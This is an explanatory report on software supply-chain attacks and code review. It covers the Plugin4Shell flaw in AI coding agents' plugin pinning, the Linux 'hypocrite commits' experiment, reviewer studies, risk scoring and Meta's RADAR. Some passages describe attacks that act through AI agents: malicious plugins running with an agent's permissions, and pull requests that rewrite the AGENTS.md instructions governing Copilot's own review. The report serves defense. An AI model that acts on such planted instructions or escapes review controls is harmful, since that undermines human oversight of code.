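GitGuardian advises configuring the waiting period in every package manager on a machine, even unused ones, because an agent may choose pip when the company has configured only uv, another Python tool. An agent could still override the setting, but would be less likely to do so by accident.

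The main drawback of waiting to update is that it also delays fixes. When a project publishes a security fix, attackers can compare the two versions to find the flaw, which leaves every project that hasn't updated exposed. In that case, a three-day wait could do more harm than good.

Treating the two kinds of update differently resolves much of this conflict. Dependabot waits before proposing routine updates but proposes fixes for known vulnerabilities without the delay. For a routine update, a three-day wait usually does very little harm. For a security fix, the urgency depends on whether the project uses the vulnerable code and whether outsiders can reach it. If they can, it makes sense to update as soon as a person has compared the old and new packages, including any dependencies the new version adds. The exception should require an entry in a vulnerability database, because letting a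 release skip the wait on its author's description alone would mean relying on the declared type again.

GitHub now offers malware warnings for packages that a project has already installed. GitHub's *Dependabot now detects malware in npm dependencies* (2026) announced them in March as an optional setting, and GitHub's *Dependabot alerts on malicious packages across more ecosystems* (2026) announced their extension to PyPI and other registries in July. The warnings work only if someone has reported the package. In the axios case, the first automatic update took five minutes, so a warning would mainly have prompted projects to start cleaning up.

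### Hashes, provenance and install scripts

An integrity hash is a fingerprint of a file's exact contents. If a lockfile contains one, the package manager computes the hash of whatever it downloads and rejects a file that doesn't match. This prevents anyone from replacing a package after the project has adopted it. It doesn't help if the package was already malicious when the project adopted it, because the lockfile then records the malicious file's hash.

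Commit hashes serve the same purpose for GitHub Actions. A project that had pinned changed-files to an earlier commit would not have followed the moved tags. Eclipse Foundation's *[Eclipse iceoryx] Security Breach in tj-actions/changed-files GitHub Action* advised projects to replace tags with hashes for this reason and mentioned that Dependabot can keep the hashes up to date.

Automatic updates can defeat the purpose of pinning. In the trivy-action attack, GitGuardian found a few cases in which Renovate had replaced a pinned hash with the malicious one while the version number stayed the same. A reviewer would have seen one long string of letters and digits replace another. GitGuardian recommends stopping Renovate from changing a hash unless the version changes too. Someone still has to update the pins, or the project will keep running old code with known flaws.

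Signed provenance is a statement, signed by the build service, that names the repository, commit and build process that produced a package. Users can check it before they install the package. If a project's releases normally carry signed provenance, a release that someone uploads by hand from a stolen account will stand out because it lacks it. A related feature, trusted publishing, lets an approved build service publish a package without a long-lived password that someone could steal.

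Neither helps if the attacker controls the build. ChainDrop began when attackers compromised keyv's automated release process and published version 6.0.0 through trusted publishing. In June, attackers had used trusted publishing to republish all of one vendor's packages in a single day. Provenance records for such a release could be accurate, since the project's own build system did produce it. Maintainers have to set up their releases to create these records, which are useful only if users check them.

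A narrower defense is to block install scripts, which an npm package can use to run code automatically during installation, before the project uses the package itself. ChainDrop started with such a script. In the Databricks study, 78% of compromised versions had added or changed an install script, compared with 4% of the packages that attackers had created themselves. A new install script in an established package is therefore a useful warning sign, and turning scripts off would have blocked a common starting point for these attacks.

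Some honest packages use install scripts to compile parts of themselves or download files they need, and may not work if those scripts are blocked. A project can allow scripts only for a short list of packages, but it has to maintain the list, and a hijacked package may be on it. Blocking install scripts also doesn't stop malicious code in the library itself, which runs when the program uses it. The malicious code in event-stream, for example, was designed to activate during Copay's own build.

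### Plugin4Shell

A pin protects a project only if the software that installs the code enforces it. In September 2026, AIR Security's *Plugin4Shell* reported that Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex, GitHub Copilot and Google's Gemini CLI did not enforce pins.

These agents can install plugins, which give them new tools or instructions. Users find plugins in a marketplace, which may review a plugin's code at one commit and pin that commit's hash. The agent then fetches the code from the plugin's own repository. AIR found that the agents requested the pinned commit from Git but never checked that they had received it. Someone who controlled the repository could make the request return different code while the marketplace still showed the reviewed version.

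If automatic updates were on, this required no action from the user. A plugin runs with the agent's permissions, which are often those of the employee using the agent, so a malicious plugin could reach the same files and internal systems as the agent. Organizations that had correctly reviewed and pinned their plugins were also exposed, because the agent installed something other than what they had reviewed and pinned.

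To use the flaw, an attacker needs control of a plugin's repository. The original owner has that control, and AIR's earlier research suggests that others can get it. AIR reported there that 925 skills, used by 134,000 agents, had been hijacked through their repositories. AIR sells its own plugin marketplace, which it describes as unaffected. Its headline figure of millions of agents counts vulnerable agents, not known victims.

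The fix has to be in the agent, because the agent lacked the necessary check. After fetching the code, it can compare the hash of the commit it received with the pinned hash and stop if they differ. According to AIR, a marketplace can block one form of the attack by accepting plugins only from hosts with stricter naming rules, which in effect means only GitHub. That would exclude other hosts the agents support, and it wouldn't protect Gemini CLI, which was vulnerable to a different form of the attack.

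Digital Matters' *Plugin4Shell* (2026) lists the flaw as fixed in Claude Code 2.1.179 and later, and in Codex 0.146.0 and later. Sakis's *Plugin4Shell* (2026) reported on September 21 that GitHub Copilot had no fix yet and that Gemini CLI, which Google had discontinued, would not get one. Users of an unfixed agent can reduce the risk by turning off automatic plugin updates and removing plugins they don't need.

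## Small bug fixes that carry a flaw, and what reviewers catch

A bug fix is supposed to change what a program does. Comparing syntax trees or compiled output can clear a formatting change, but it doesn't help here because they will differ whether the fix is sound or flawed. Someone has to judge whether the new behavior is right. A flaw can go unnoticed because the fix looks trivial. It changes a few lines and solves a real problem, so reviewers have little reason to argue about it.

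Projects that sort changes by risk would normally send a small bug fix to a reviewer, because it touches product code. Bug fixes are therefore a good place to measure how much a full review catches. Any argument for reviewing other changes less depends on that figure, since skipping a review does little harm if the review would have missed the problem anyway.

### Flaws in honest fixes

Developers sometimes introduce a vulnerability by accident while fixing something else. *On the Feasibility of Stealthily Introducing Vulnerabilities in Open-Source Software*, by Wu and Lu, describes a one-line fix to the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system. When the kernel failed to register a certain device, it seemed to keep memory it no longer needed, so the fix released that memory. But another function already released the same memory after a failure, so the kernel could now use memory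 it had already released. Attackers can sometimes exploit this kind of flaw, called a use-after-free, to take over a computer. The fix looked like ordinary cleanup, and the flaw stayed in the kernel for five years.

Qiushi Wu and Kangjie Lu of the University of Minnesota looked for similar cases among published kernel vulnerabilities that they could trace to a particular commit. They called a patch (a proposed change) minor if it changed fewer than 30 lines and added no features. Minor patches had caused 138 of the vulnerabilities, or 9.8%. To work out the risk of any one minor patch, we would also need to know how many minor patches the kernel accepts. Wu and Lu attributed some of the vulnerabilities to carelessness, because they were easy to spot, but most to the complexity of the code.

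They also estimated how often the kernel's maintainers catch a use-after-free before it enters the code. For January 2015 to August 2020, they divided the number of these flaws that maintainers had blocked by the total number blocked or merged, which gave 56.6% for their baseline group.

The true catch rate is probably lower, because nobody can count merged flaws that are still undiscovered. If maintainers block 57 flaws and 43 get through, the catch rate is 57%. If developers later find another 20 in the merged code, the rate drops to about 48%. The estimate also covers only one type of flaw in one project, whose reviewers are stricter than most.

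### The "hypocrite commits" experiment

Wu and Lu wanted to find out whether someone could deliberately introduce a flaw through a small bug fix, as honest developers had done by accident. They used the term "hypocrite commit" for a small patch that seems to improve the code but introduces a more serious problem. In August 2020 they tested this on the kernel's maintainers, to whom anyone can email a patch.

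Wu and Lu (2020), in *Clarifications on the “hypocrite commit” work (FAQ)*, describe the procedure. For each of three real but minor bugs, they wrote a wrong or incomplete fix that would have created a use-after-free. Each patch changed fewer than five lines. They also prepared correct versions. If a maintainer replied that a flawed patch looked good, the researchers would immediately point out the flaw, ask the maintainer not to apply the patch, and send the correct one, to keep the flawed code inside the email exchange.

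Pavel Machek (2021), a kernel developer, quotes a timeline compiled by the Linux Foundation's Technical Advisory Board, which represents kernel developers. The timeline lists five patches emailed under two invented identities between August 4 and August 21.

The paper presented the experiment as a safe demonstration that a malicious contributor could get such flaws into the kernel. The IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, a leading security conference, accepted it with ratings in the top 5% of submissions. Derek Jones pointed out on his blog that the paper didn't report what had happened to the three patches.

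The outcome became clear only in spring 2021, when the affair drew wide attention and the researchers disclosed their patches. The Linux news site LWN went through them, and destinyland, in *Linux Stops Reverting Most University of Minnesota Patches, Admits Good Faith*, quotes its findings. The conference's program committee published its own statement, IEEE S&P (2021), and so did the university, in University of Minnesota's *Statement from Computer Science & Engineering confirming Linux Technical Advisory Board findings* (2021). The accounts don't fully agree:

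| Account | Patches in the study | What happened to them |
|---|---|---|
| Wu and Lu, December 2020 | Three, all flawed | Maintainers agreed not to apply them after the researchers pointed out the flaws |
| LWN, quoted by destinyland | Four, of which three were flawed | Maintainers accepted none of the three, though not always because of the flaw |
| IEEE S&P, May 6, 2021 | Four, of which three were flawed | The valid patch entered the kernel; maintainers turned down the other three, for reasons not necessarily related to the flaws |
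| University of Minnesota, May 9, 2021 | Four, of which three were flawed | All four stopped at the review stage |

The researchers meant the fourth patch to add a flaw, but they made a mistake and the code they sent was correct. The fifth patch on the advisory board's list was an ordinary bug fix that someone accidentally sent from one of the false accounts. It was presumably the August 4 patch, since the university dates the study's own patches from August 9.

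Maintainers rejected all three patches, according to the later accounts, but the researchers' first account makes the experiment sound like a success. Their procedure was to point out a flaw only after a maintainer had approved the patch, so readers could assume that maintainers had approved all three. The program committee called the paper's description of the patches ambiguous and in places misleading, and concluded that the experiments did not convincingly support its main claims.

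The advisory board was too generous in taking the same patches as proof that review worked. TechRadar's *Linux review board says rogue researchers did not successfully insert buggy patches* quotes the board's finding that kernel developers had "caught, or ignored" every invalid patch. But a maintainer who ignores a patch hasn't found its flaw. Neither has one who rejects it for another reason, and who might accept it once the sender has dealt with that objection.

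Three patches are also too few to show much. If maintainers accepted half of all patches like these, they would still reject three in a row one time in eight, and if they accepted 63%, about one time in twenty. So the result makes a very high acceptance rate unlikely but is compatible with almost any lower rate. All three patches also carried the same type of flaw and came from the same small team. The paper's count of past use-after-free flaws is better evidence of what kernel review misses, though it attracted far less attention than the experiment.

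### The ban and the second review

The university's ban from kernel development followed a different set of patches. On April 6, 2021, Aditya Pakki, a member of the same research group, posted a patch to the kernel's network file system. According to *Intentionally buggy commits for fame—and papers* (Edge, 2021), one developer questioned it the next day and another rejected it the day after that.

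On April 20 Greg Kroah-Hartman, who maintains the kernel's stable versions, accused the group of sending patches it knew to be invalid in order to test the review process again. He told maintainers to reject any patch from the university's addresses unless the sender could prove it was a valid fix. He also prepared to revert 190 of the university's earlier commits and listed 68 more that needed a closer look. Pakki said the new patches came from an analysis tool he had written, but Kroah-Hartman did not believe him. The next day, in the University of Minnesota's *Statement from CS&E on Linux Kernel research* (2021), the computer science department confirmed the ban and suspended the research.

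Pakki was apparently telling the truth. On April 22 the advisory board said the recent patches seemed to have been sent in good faith, and the university later described them as unnecessary and of poor quality. A message accompanying further reverts on April 29 still contained the phrase "bad faith". After the researchers apologized, Machek asked whether the kernel developers owed them an apology too. The maintainers could not tell from the patches alone whether they were looking at a deliberate test or careless work with a new tool.

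The ban would not have stopped the original experiment either, because those patches came from Gmail addresses. Before the affair, a university address may even have helped a weak patch get through review. Edge suggests maintainers may look less closely at a simple bug fix from an academic sender.

The developers soon found that they couldn't just revert everything, since many of the commits fixed real bugs. They reviewed them again instead. Tom's Hardware's *Linux Foundation Issues Frosty Final Judgment in UMN Scandal* gives the advisory board's results for all 435 commits associated with the university:

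| Result of the second review | Commits |
|---|---|
| Correct | 349 |
| Incorrect and in need of fixing | 39 |
| Already fixed by a later commit | 25 |
| No longer relevant | 12 |
| Older than the research group | 9 |
| Removed at the author's request | 1 |

Kroah-Hartman at first called the submissions "almost universally wrong", but 80% of them were correct. Tom's Hardware's *Linux 5.13 Release Candidate 3 Fixes 37 Patches From Banned University* reports that corrections for 37 of the commits went into a test version of the kernel that May, and that more than 80 developers had helped.

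The second review is a larger test of kernel review than the experiment that led to it. At least 39 of the 435 commits that maintainers had accepted were wrong. Later commits had already fixed another 25, and if those were wrong too, the total is 64, or about 15%. That figure can't show how often reviewers catch flaws, because it leaves out the patches that maintainers rejected. Many of the errors may have had nothing to do with security. The group also worked on obscure problems that rarely occur in practice, where mistakes are hard to notice. Still, in ordinary review, maintainers had accepted dozens of faulty patches from people who were trying to help, and a more thorough review found them.

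Willy Tarreau, a kernel developer, explained in the comments on Edge's article why the first review can't always be that thorough. Each patch came with a good reason for its fix. To verify that reason, a reviewer has to repeat the analysis the author should have done, and a project that required this for every patch would make little progress. Maintainers save time by trusting people with a reputation to lose. Another developer, Guenter Roeck, told Lu that he was now much less inclined to take minor bug fixes from people he didn't know. Judging patches by their author makes it harder for honest newcomers to contribute, and it would not have stopped Jia Tan, who spent two years earning the xz project's trust.

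### The ethical dispute

The objections had begun months before the ban. Lu posted the paper's abstract on Twitter in November 2020, and soon afterward four security specialists, including Linderud and Torres-Arias, wrote to the conference. In their letter, *Ethics concerns about paper accepted for publication*, they objected that the researchers had experimented on developers with no sign of ethical approval. They feared that exploitable code had entered the kernel, and that nobody could tell which commits were malicious. Kernel developers copy many fixes into older versions automatically, so a flawed patch could have spread without the later correction. The specialists also warned that open-source developers might stop trusting academics.

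Wu and Lu replied in their FAQ that they had studied a process, not individuals, had collected no personal data, and had kept every flawed patch out of the kernel. The university's institutional review board, which rules on research involving people, had decided that this was not human research, but Wu and Lu admitted that they had asked the board only after the experiment. They also apologized for wasting maintainers' time, which they had tried to limit by keeping the patches short and fixing three real bugs.

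The program committee at first accepted the review board's decision and kept the paper. It reopened the case in April 2021 and found that the board had not received enough detail about the experiment. The committee then applied the Menlo Report, a US guideline for ethical research on computer systems. Its members disagreed over whether the study was strictly human-subjects research, but concluded that it had violated people's right to decide whether to take part. They also judged that a controlled experiment on a simulated project would have been at least as informative, with much less potential for harm.

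The researchers withdrew the paper before the committee could vote on retracting it. In their letter of April 26, Wu and Lu (2021) explained that they didn't want to benefit from an improperly conducted study or have others copy its methods.

Some observers thought the reaction was excessive. In the comments on LWN's *The TAB report on the UMN affair* (2021), one person compared the experiment to the fake phishing emails that companies send to test their staff. Another replied that someone senior approves those tests and that employees have usually agreed to the company's terms. Nobody with authority over the kernel had approved the hypocrite commits.

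The researchers had a serious reason for secrecy. In *An open letter to the Linux community* (Lu, 2021), they explained that maintainers who knew about the study would have been on the lookout for the patches. Judging by later experiments on reviewers, such a warning would probably have spoiled the measurement. But a few of the project's leaders could have approved the study without alerting the maintainers who would receive the patches. In their withdrawal letter, the researchers themselves described consulting community leaders beforehand as the right approach.

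The university and the kernel developers eventually reconciled. The advisory board recommended that an experienced developer check the university's patches before submission. Board member Kees Cook (2021) thanked the group for its earlier bug fixes and its apology.

### How many reviewers find a planted flaw

Researchers can avoid most of these problems by planting flaws in code that nobody will use and recruiting volunteers to review it. Braz, Fregnan and colleagues (2021) did this in *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?* with 146 participants, 105 of whom had at least three years of professional experience. The participants agreed to a study of code review and learned only after the first review that it was about security. The researchers therefore had both consent and surprise, which Wu and Lu had thought incompatible.

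Each participant reviewed a change of about 140 lines to a program that manages employees' vacations. The change contained one of two vulnerabilities, assigned at random, both caused by unchecked user input. One was SQL injection, which programming textbooks often use as an example. The program put the user's text directly into a database command, so an attacker could alter the command. In the other version, the program accepted a number without checking its range, so a user could gain an unfair advantage by entering a negative one. The diff contained everything a reviewer needed to find either flaw. The researchers also planted an ordinary bug to check that participants were making an effort.

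After the first review, the researchers told participants that the code contained a vulnerability, without naming the type, and let them look again. A significant share of those who had missed it now found it, but 60 of the 146 (41%) still did not. Participants found the SQL injection much more easily than the unchecked number. Their performance also varied with how often they did code reviews.

Even with a warning, only 59% of these reviewers found a flaw that was entirely visible in the diff and required no special expertise. In practice, reviewers rarely get a warning. The kernel flaw that lasted five years was also harder to spot because it required knowledge of a function outside the diff.

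A second reviewer would help. If two people each had a 59% chance of finding a flaw and missed flaws independently, at least one of them would find it 83% of the time. The real gain would probably be smaller, because both would tend to miss the same difficult flaws. *Software Security during Modern Code Review* (2022) cites earlier work which found that needing several reviewers can make manual security review expensive and impractical.

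### What instructions change

The effect of the warning suggests that some reviewers know enough to find a flaw but aren't looking for one. Braz and colleagues cite a study of Chromium, the open-source project behind Google's Chrome browser, in which only about 1% of review comments concerned possible security flaws.

Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (2022), in *Less is More*, tested this explanation directly with 150 participants, 65% of whom said they reviewed code every day. The code contained two vulnerabilities. One was an error message that revealed sensitive information, and the other was the use of an outdated encryption method. The researchers divided the participants into four groups:

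- The first received no special instructions.
- The second learned that the researchers were interested in security problems, and received a definition of a vulnerability.
- The third received the same information and a security checklist based on one from OWASP, a foundation that publishes security guidance.
- The fourth received a shorter checklist, tailored to this change and to the flaws in it.

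Asking participants to focus on security made them eight times more likely to find the vulnerabilities. The checklists brought no significant further improvement, even the one the researchers wrote knowing which vulnerabilities the code contained.

The eightfold increase could be in probability or in odds, which statisticians often use for this kind of comparison. If it is in probability, at most one in eight reviewers without instructions can have found a given flaw, because eight times any higher share would exceed 100%. If it is in odds, the starting share could be higher. For example, multiplying the odds by eight would raise a detection rate of 30% to 77%. Either way, a single sentence of instruction made a large difference.

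This is encouraging because projects can add such a sentence with almost no effort, but the effect may fade with repetition. The participants reviewed one change and knew that someone was interested in the result, whereas a maintainer who reads the same reminder on every patch may stop noticing it. A project could reserve the reminder for changes, however small, where a flaw would do the most damage, such as those that handle memory, passwords or input from strangers.

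The result also suggests that a title like "minor fix" may make reviewers find fewer security problems, if telling them to look for such problems makes them find more. Neither experiment tested this, but it would be easy to test by showing two groups the same flawed change, with a reassuring title for one group and a neutral title for the other.

### Tools and AI reviewers

Since reviewers miss so much, Wu and Lu recommended more automated testing of patches, including fuzzing, which runs a program on huge numbers of generated inputs to see whether it fails. Kernel developers already use fuzzing, but it seldom reaches code that runs only after an error, and it can't easily test drivers without the hardware they control. Wu and Lu also suggested making contributors promise not to introduce bugs on purpose, but that would do little to deter someone already using a false name.

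Tools have so far had limited success against deliberate attacks. *Not In My Git Yard* (Kokkonis, Marcozzi and Zacchiroli, 2026) states that only luck and manual review stopped the known attempts to plant backdoors in widely used open-source projects. The PHP commits and the xz backdoor were both stopped this way.

AI reviewers could change this, because a language model can check every patch for security flaws without the boredom a human reviewer might feel. But accuracy on one kind of review doesn't carry over to another. A model that could always tell whether a commit changed a program's behavior, as Ayub and colleagues asked GPT-5 to do, would be little use here because it would flag every bug fix, sound or not. The model has to recognize whether the new behavior is dangerous, which often depends on code outside the diff.

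A fair test would give an AI reviewer the original patches behind known vulnerabilities, such as the 138 that Wu and Lu collected, mixed with a much larger number of sound fixes, because flawed fixes are rare. If 5 of every 1,000 small fixes carry a serious flaw, a reviewer that catches 90% of these but also flags 10% of the sound ones would flag about 104 fixes, of which only four or five would be flawed. On a test set that was half flawed and half sound, nine out of ten fixes flagged by the same reviewer would be flawed. The test would also need recent vulnerabilities, because a model's training data may include descriptions of the older ones.

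## How changes are sorted by risk

Few projects have enough reviewers to read every change closely, so many use written rules or software to decide how much review each change gets. This is risk sorting, and it relies on four main signals:

| Signal | What the system examines | Example of a rule |
|---|---|---|
| Location | The files and folders the change touches | Changes to the login code need the security team's approval |
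| Declared type | What the author says the change is | A tag in the commit message skips the tests |
| Statistical score | Features that went with failures in the past | The riskiest 10% of changes need a second reviewer |
| An AI's reading of the diff | The added and removed lines | A language model can approve a change that affects only formatting |

Some systems also consider who or what wrote the change.

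### Code owners

GitHub has supported sorting by location since July 2017, when GitHub's *Introducing code owners* (2017) announced a file called CODEOWNERS. Each line pairs a file pattern with the people or teams responsible for the matching files:

```
*             @core-team
/docs/        @writers
/src/login/   @security-team
```

In this example, GitHub automatically asks the security team to review any pull request that touches the login folder. If several lines match a file, the last one applies, so moving the first line to the bottom would make the core team responsible for everything.

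GitHub's *About code owners* explains that a request for review doesn't block a merge unless an administrator turns on a separate setting that requires an owner's approval. One owner's approval is then enough, even if the line names several. A line can also list a folder without an owner, as a project might do for its documentation, and anyone with write access can then approve changes to that folder.

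Mistakes in the CODEOWNERS file tend to reduce review. GitHub skips any line with invalid syntax and assigns no owner if the named person doesn't exist or lacks write access. A folder could therefore lose its only owner when someone leaves the company, even if nobody edited the rule. GitHub highlights errors when someone opens the file on the site, so it makes sense to check it there after staff changes.

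GitHub applies the CODEOWNERS file from the branch that will receive the change. A pull request therefore can't alter the rules for its own review, but once merged it could alter them for later pull requests. GitHub therefore recommends giving the CODEOWNERS file an owner too.

A rule can also cover more than its author intended. For example, a rule that assigns no owner to the documentation folder also applies to Sphinx's `conf.py`, which runs as code.

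### Skipping tests

Projects use similar rules to save time on automated tests. GitHub's *Triggering a workflow* shows how to skip a workflow, which is a set of automated jobs, when a change affects only the `docs` folder. The workflow still runs if any changed file is outside that folder. The build tool project Pants (2022) wanted such a rule because it saw no reason to run tests and style checks when no code had changed.

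Pants accepted a change into its main branch only after certain checks had passed, and GitHub treats the checks of a skipped workflow as pending. Skipping the workflow for documentation edits therefore blocked the edits it was supposed to speed up.

By contrast, a single job skipped by a condition inside a workflow reports "Success" and does not block the merge, even if it is a required check, according to GitHub's *Troubleshooting required status checks*. A successful result can therefore mean either that the tests passed or that they never ran. This can also happen by accident when a required job depends on another job that fails, because GitHub then skips the required job, which may not block the merge. Projects can prevent this by setting the required job to run regardless of how earlier jobs end.

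Authors can also use the declared type to skip tests. GitHub's *Skipping workflow runs* lists tags, such as `[skip ci]`, that skip tests when included in a commit message. The attacker who put a backdoor into PHP used a similar tag before "Fix typo". On GitHub, if the skipped check is required, the merge stays blocked until someone pushes a new commit without the tag. Projects that run tests without requiring them to pass lack this protection.

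### When an AI's approval counts

Until recently, GitHub's AI assistant, Copilot, could comment on a pull request but not approve it. On September 1, 2026, GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026) announced that administrators can let Copilot's approval count toward the number of approvals a project requires. The feature is in public preview and off by default. Every Copilot review now assesses whether the pull request is ready to approve, but this assessment doesn't count toward merging unless the project has turned approvals on.

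If a project requires one approval and accepts Copilot's, a change could be merged before anyone but its author has read it. A Copilot review usually takes less than 30 seconds, according to GitHub's documentation. GitHub cancels the approval if someone adds commits afterward. Administrators can choose which file paths Copilot may approve, so a project could accept its approval for documentation and still require a person's approval for the login code. The announcement includes no figures on how often Copilot approves a flawed change.

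In June, GitHub (2026) let administrators exclude files from what Copilot can read during a review. Once Copilot's approvals count, a project that uses this option should prevent Copilot from approving changes to the excluded files. Copilot also follows review instructions in repository files such as `AGENTS.md`. It reads them from the branch under review, which lets authors test new instructions before merging them. But this also lets a pull request change the instructions for its own review, which CODEOWNERS prevents. Changes to instruction files should always need a person's approval.

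### Meta's Diff Risk Score

*Moving Faster and Reducing Risk* (Abreu, Murali and colleagues, 2024) describes how Meta used to suspend changes during busy periods such as Black Friday, a practice called a code freeze. At first the release team decided what to hold back. Later, experts listed risky paths and froze only the changes that touched them. Meta then replaced these location-based rules with a statistical score.

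The list needed constant updating and treated every change to a listed path alike. Abreu and colleagues object that a change that only adds comments has no risk, wherever it is. This is nearly always true, with exceptions such as the Go comments that decide which files go into a build.

The Diff Risk Score estimates how likely a change is to cause an incident, meaning a serious fault that affects users. The first version described in the paper used logistic regression, a statistical method that combines weighted features into a probability. The team chose about a dozen features from nearly 100. They included the number of files changed, the complexity of those files, whether the files had been involved in an earlier incident, and how many changes the author had made before, but none of the chosen features described what the new code does.

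The team then trained language models on past changes, each marked according to whether it had caused an incident. The models read the title, the author's test plan and the code. The researchers tested both approaches on about 181,000 changes from July to October 2023, which included 305 that had caused incidents:

| Share of changes held back | Incidents caught by the regression | Incidents caught by the best language model |
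|---|---|---|
| 5% | 18.7% | 26.2% |
| 10% | 27.9% | 42.3% |
| 50% | 84.6% | 88.5% |

Holding back 10% of changes at random would catch about 10% of incidents, so both models did much better than chance. The language model read the title, so it also used the declared type. The paper doesn't measure how much a reassuring title lowers the score, which would be easy to test by scoring the same change under several titles.

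Engineers at Meta wanted to know why the risk score had flagged their changes, so Liu, Jabre and colleagues built a tool that highlights the parts of a diff the model weighted most heavily (*A Preliminary Study on Explaining Risk of Code Changes*, 2026). The top two highlighted blocks covered the lines behind an outage about 54% of the time, and engineers had to read only 26% of the changed lines on average.

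The tool never highlights test files, because the researchers gave test files a weight of zero after reasoning that they are rarely the root cause of an outage. This is reasonable for accidental outages, but it would have steered a reader away from the files that held most of the xz backdoor. The setting affects only the highlights, not the risk score.

### What a flag means

Adams, Banga and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta*, give an example in which the Diff Risk Score flags 10% of changes and catches 60% of those that cause incidents. Suppose a company makes 1,000 changes, of which 10 are harmful:

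| | Changes | Harmful | Share harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 100 | 6 | 6% |
| Not flagged | 900 | 4 | 0.44% |

A reviewer of the flagged group will see six harmful changes, compared with one in a random group of the same size. At the 59% detection rate of the forewarned reviewers in Braz and colleagues' first study, they would find three or four of the six.

The other four harmful changes are in the group that gets light review. An unflagged change has a 0.44% chance of being harmful, compared with 1% for the average change. The score cuts the risk by a little more than half, so unflagged changes look safe mostly because harmful changes are rare.

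Harmful changes are even rarer at Meta, where about two in a thousand cause outages, according to Liu and colleagues. At that rate, 10,000 changes would include about 20 harmful ones. The score would flag 1,000 changes, of which 12 would be harmful and 988 would be false warnings. Engineers who see that many false warnings may stop taking the score seriously.

The 60% figure may also be too high. Liu and colleagues report that flagging 10% of changes catches "over 40%" of outages, consistent with the 2024 results. At 40%, six of the ten harmful changes in the table would be in the unflagged group instead of four.

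### A score based only on the change

Amazon's Prime Video has the same problem as Meta, because a faulty change during a live football match can affect millions of viewers. It usually blocks all changes during big events. In *Deployment Risk Assessment Using Diff-Aware Features*, Kurup, Vyas and colleagues (2026) tried to predict which changes were risky without using information about whoever wrote them. They left this information out partly for privacy and partly so that the risk score would work for new projects.

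One study used 2,980 changes from Prime Video, of which 149 had caused incidents. The best model caught 79% of the risky changes, and 93% of its warnings were correct. On a larger set of changes from Apache open-source projects, it caught 88% of the risky changes, but only 69% of its warnings were correct. The Prime Video result is less certain because it depends on just 149 risky changes.

The size of a change was a poor guide to its risk. The researchers rated each version of the model by its F1 score, which combines the share of risky changes caught with the share of warnings that are correct. A perfect model scores 1. A version using only measures of size, such as the number of lines added, scored 0.57, while one using only the structure and complexity of the code scored 0.81. A rule that gives small changes light review would therefore miss many risky ones. This is consistent with the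 short kernel fixes that introduced serious flaws.

Kurup and colleagues also used general-purpose language models to judge the changes directly. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5, since superseded, six examples along with each change's diff, its description, the measurements used by the statistical model and some background on the business. It caught 78% of the risky Prime Video changes, about as many as the statistical model, but only 16% of its warnings were correct. Reviewers would have had to check roughly five harmless changes for each risky one.

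### RADAR

The most detailed public account of risk sorting in practice is Adams and colleagues' paper on RADAR, the system Meta uses to approve some changes without human review. RADAR combines a change's location in the code, a risk score, an AI's reading of the diff and information about its author.

Meta built RADAR because its developers were producing code faster than people could review it. Over a year, the average human-submitted change grew by 105.9% in significant lines, and changes per developer rose by 51%. Adams and colleagues attribute more than 80% of that growth to AI agents. The share of changes reviewed within 24 hours was falling, and some large groups had thousands of changes waiting for review.

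RADAR first checks where a change came from, because different sources have to meet different conditions:

| Source | Main conditions |
|---|---|
| A fixed script that makes the same kind of edit in many places | People approve the script once; its individual changes then need no risk score or AI review |
| A similar script that uses a language model | Each change needs a low enough risk score and the AI reviewer's approval |
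| RACER, an AI agent that follows stored instructions | As above, plus a clean 60-day record for those instructions and a daily limit |
| A person | An eligible role, a link to an on-call team, no excluded files, a low enough risk score and the AI reviewer's approval |

Each set of RACER instructions qualifies on its own record. It must have caused no incidents in the past 60 days, had few changes reverted or rejected, and produced enough changes to make that record meaningful. Daily limits range from 10 to 2,000 changes. Meta permanently blocks some instructions, including any that target sensitive areas. It also excludes instructions with words such as "test" in their names, so that RACER can't change the testing system without human oversight.

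People qualify if they work in software engineering or data roles, or have made more than ten changes in the past year. Software engineering interns qualify after 60 days. RADAR excludes open-source code, code subject to US financial-reporting law and code that needs extra reviews. It also rejects changes that contain certain phrases or touch certain files.

The risk score must then be below a threshold, which Meta expresses as a percentile. P5 admits only the 5% of changes with the lowest scores, and P50 admits the lowest-scoring half. The default is P5 for people, P50 for RACER instructions on an approved list, and P20 for other AI sources. Each organization within Meta can set its own thresholds, and one effectively turned the score off for automated changes and relied on the AI reviewer.

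Static checks, which look at things like file paths and change records, "cannot determine what a code change actually does", Adams and colleagues write. That is the job of the AI reviewer, which reads the diff and sorts each part of the change into categories. These count as safe:

- refactoring that doesn't alter behavior
- removing unused code
- adding defensive checks
- adding log messages
- pure formatting
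- updating documentation or comments
- tidying imports
- adding tests
- updating static resources

The AI reviewer can approve a change automatically only if it places every part of the change in a safe category and rates its own confidence at 8 out of 10 or higher. It sends the change to a person if it finds any sign of risk, such as a bug, a security flaw, major restructuring or a high estimate of the effort needed to review the change. But according to another part of the paper, the reviewer also judges whether changes to the program's behavior are correct and low-risk enough to skip human review. This suggests that some changes outside the safe categories can also be approved automatically.

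Some categories are easier to confirm than others. A syntax-tree comparison can confirm that a change only affects formatting, but no similar check covers every refactoring, documentation edit or new test. The paper doesn't report how often the reviewer puts a change in the wrong category.

Approved changes from automated sources wait for a set time before taking effect, during which a person can still reject them. The paper doesn't state how long. A person whose change passes the first stage can merge it at once and have someone review it afterward. If the change also meets stricter criteria, it needs no human review.

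### RADAR's results

RADAR reviewed 535,290 changes and added 331,720 of them to Meta's code. At its peak, it reviewed 25,000 changes a day. Developers reverted RADAR-reviewed changes one third as often as other changes, and RADAR-reviewed changes caused incidents one fiftieth as often.

RADAR selects changes that were unlikely to cause trouble, so they would have a low incident rate even if nobody reviewed them. The rates above therefore don't show that RADAR reviews code better than people do. The 2024 results suggest how much selection alone can lower the rate. When the best language model held back the riskier half of changes, that half contained 88.5% of the incidents and the safer half contained 11.5%, about one eighth as many. RADAR also excludes sensitive files, inexperienced authors and sources with a bad record, which should widen the gap further.

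The rates are also per change reviewed, not per change landed. If all the reverts and incidents came from changes that RADAR landed, the rates per landed change would be about 1.6 times as high. The revert rate would then be a little over half the rate for other changes, and the incident rate about one thirtieth.

According to a footnote in the paper, experts examined every incident and apparently concluded that a human reviewer would not have caught any of them, although the wording is unclear. They probably had few incidents to examine. If one in 500 other changes caused an incident, RADAR's rate would be one in 25,000, or about 21 incidents in total.

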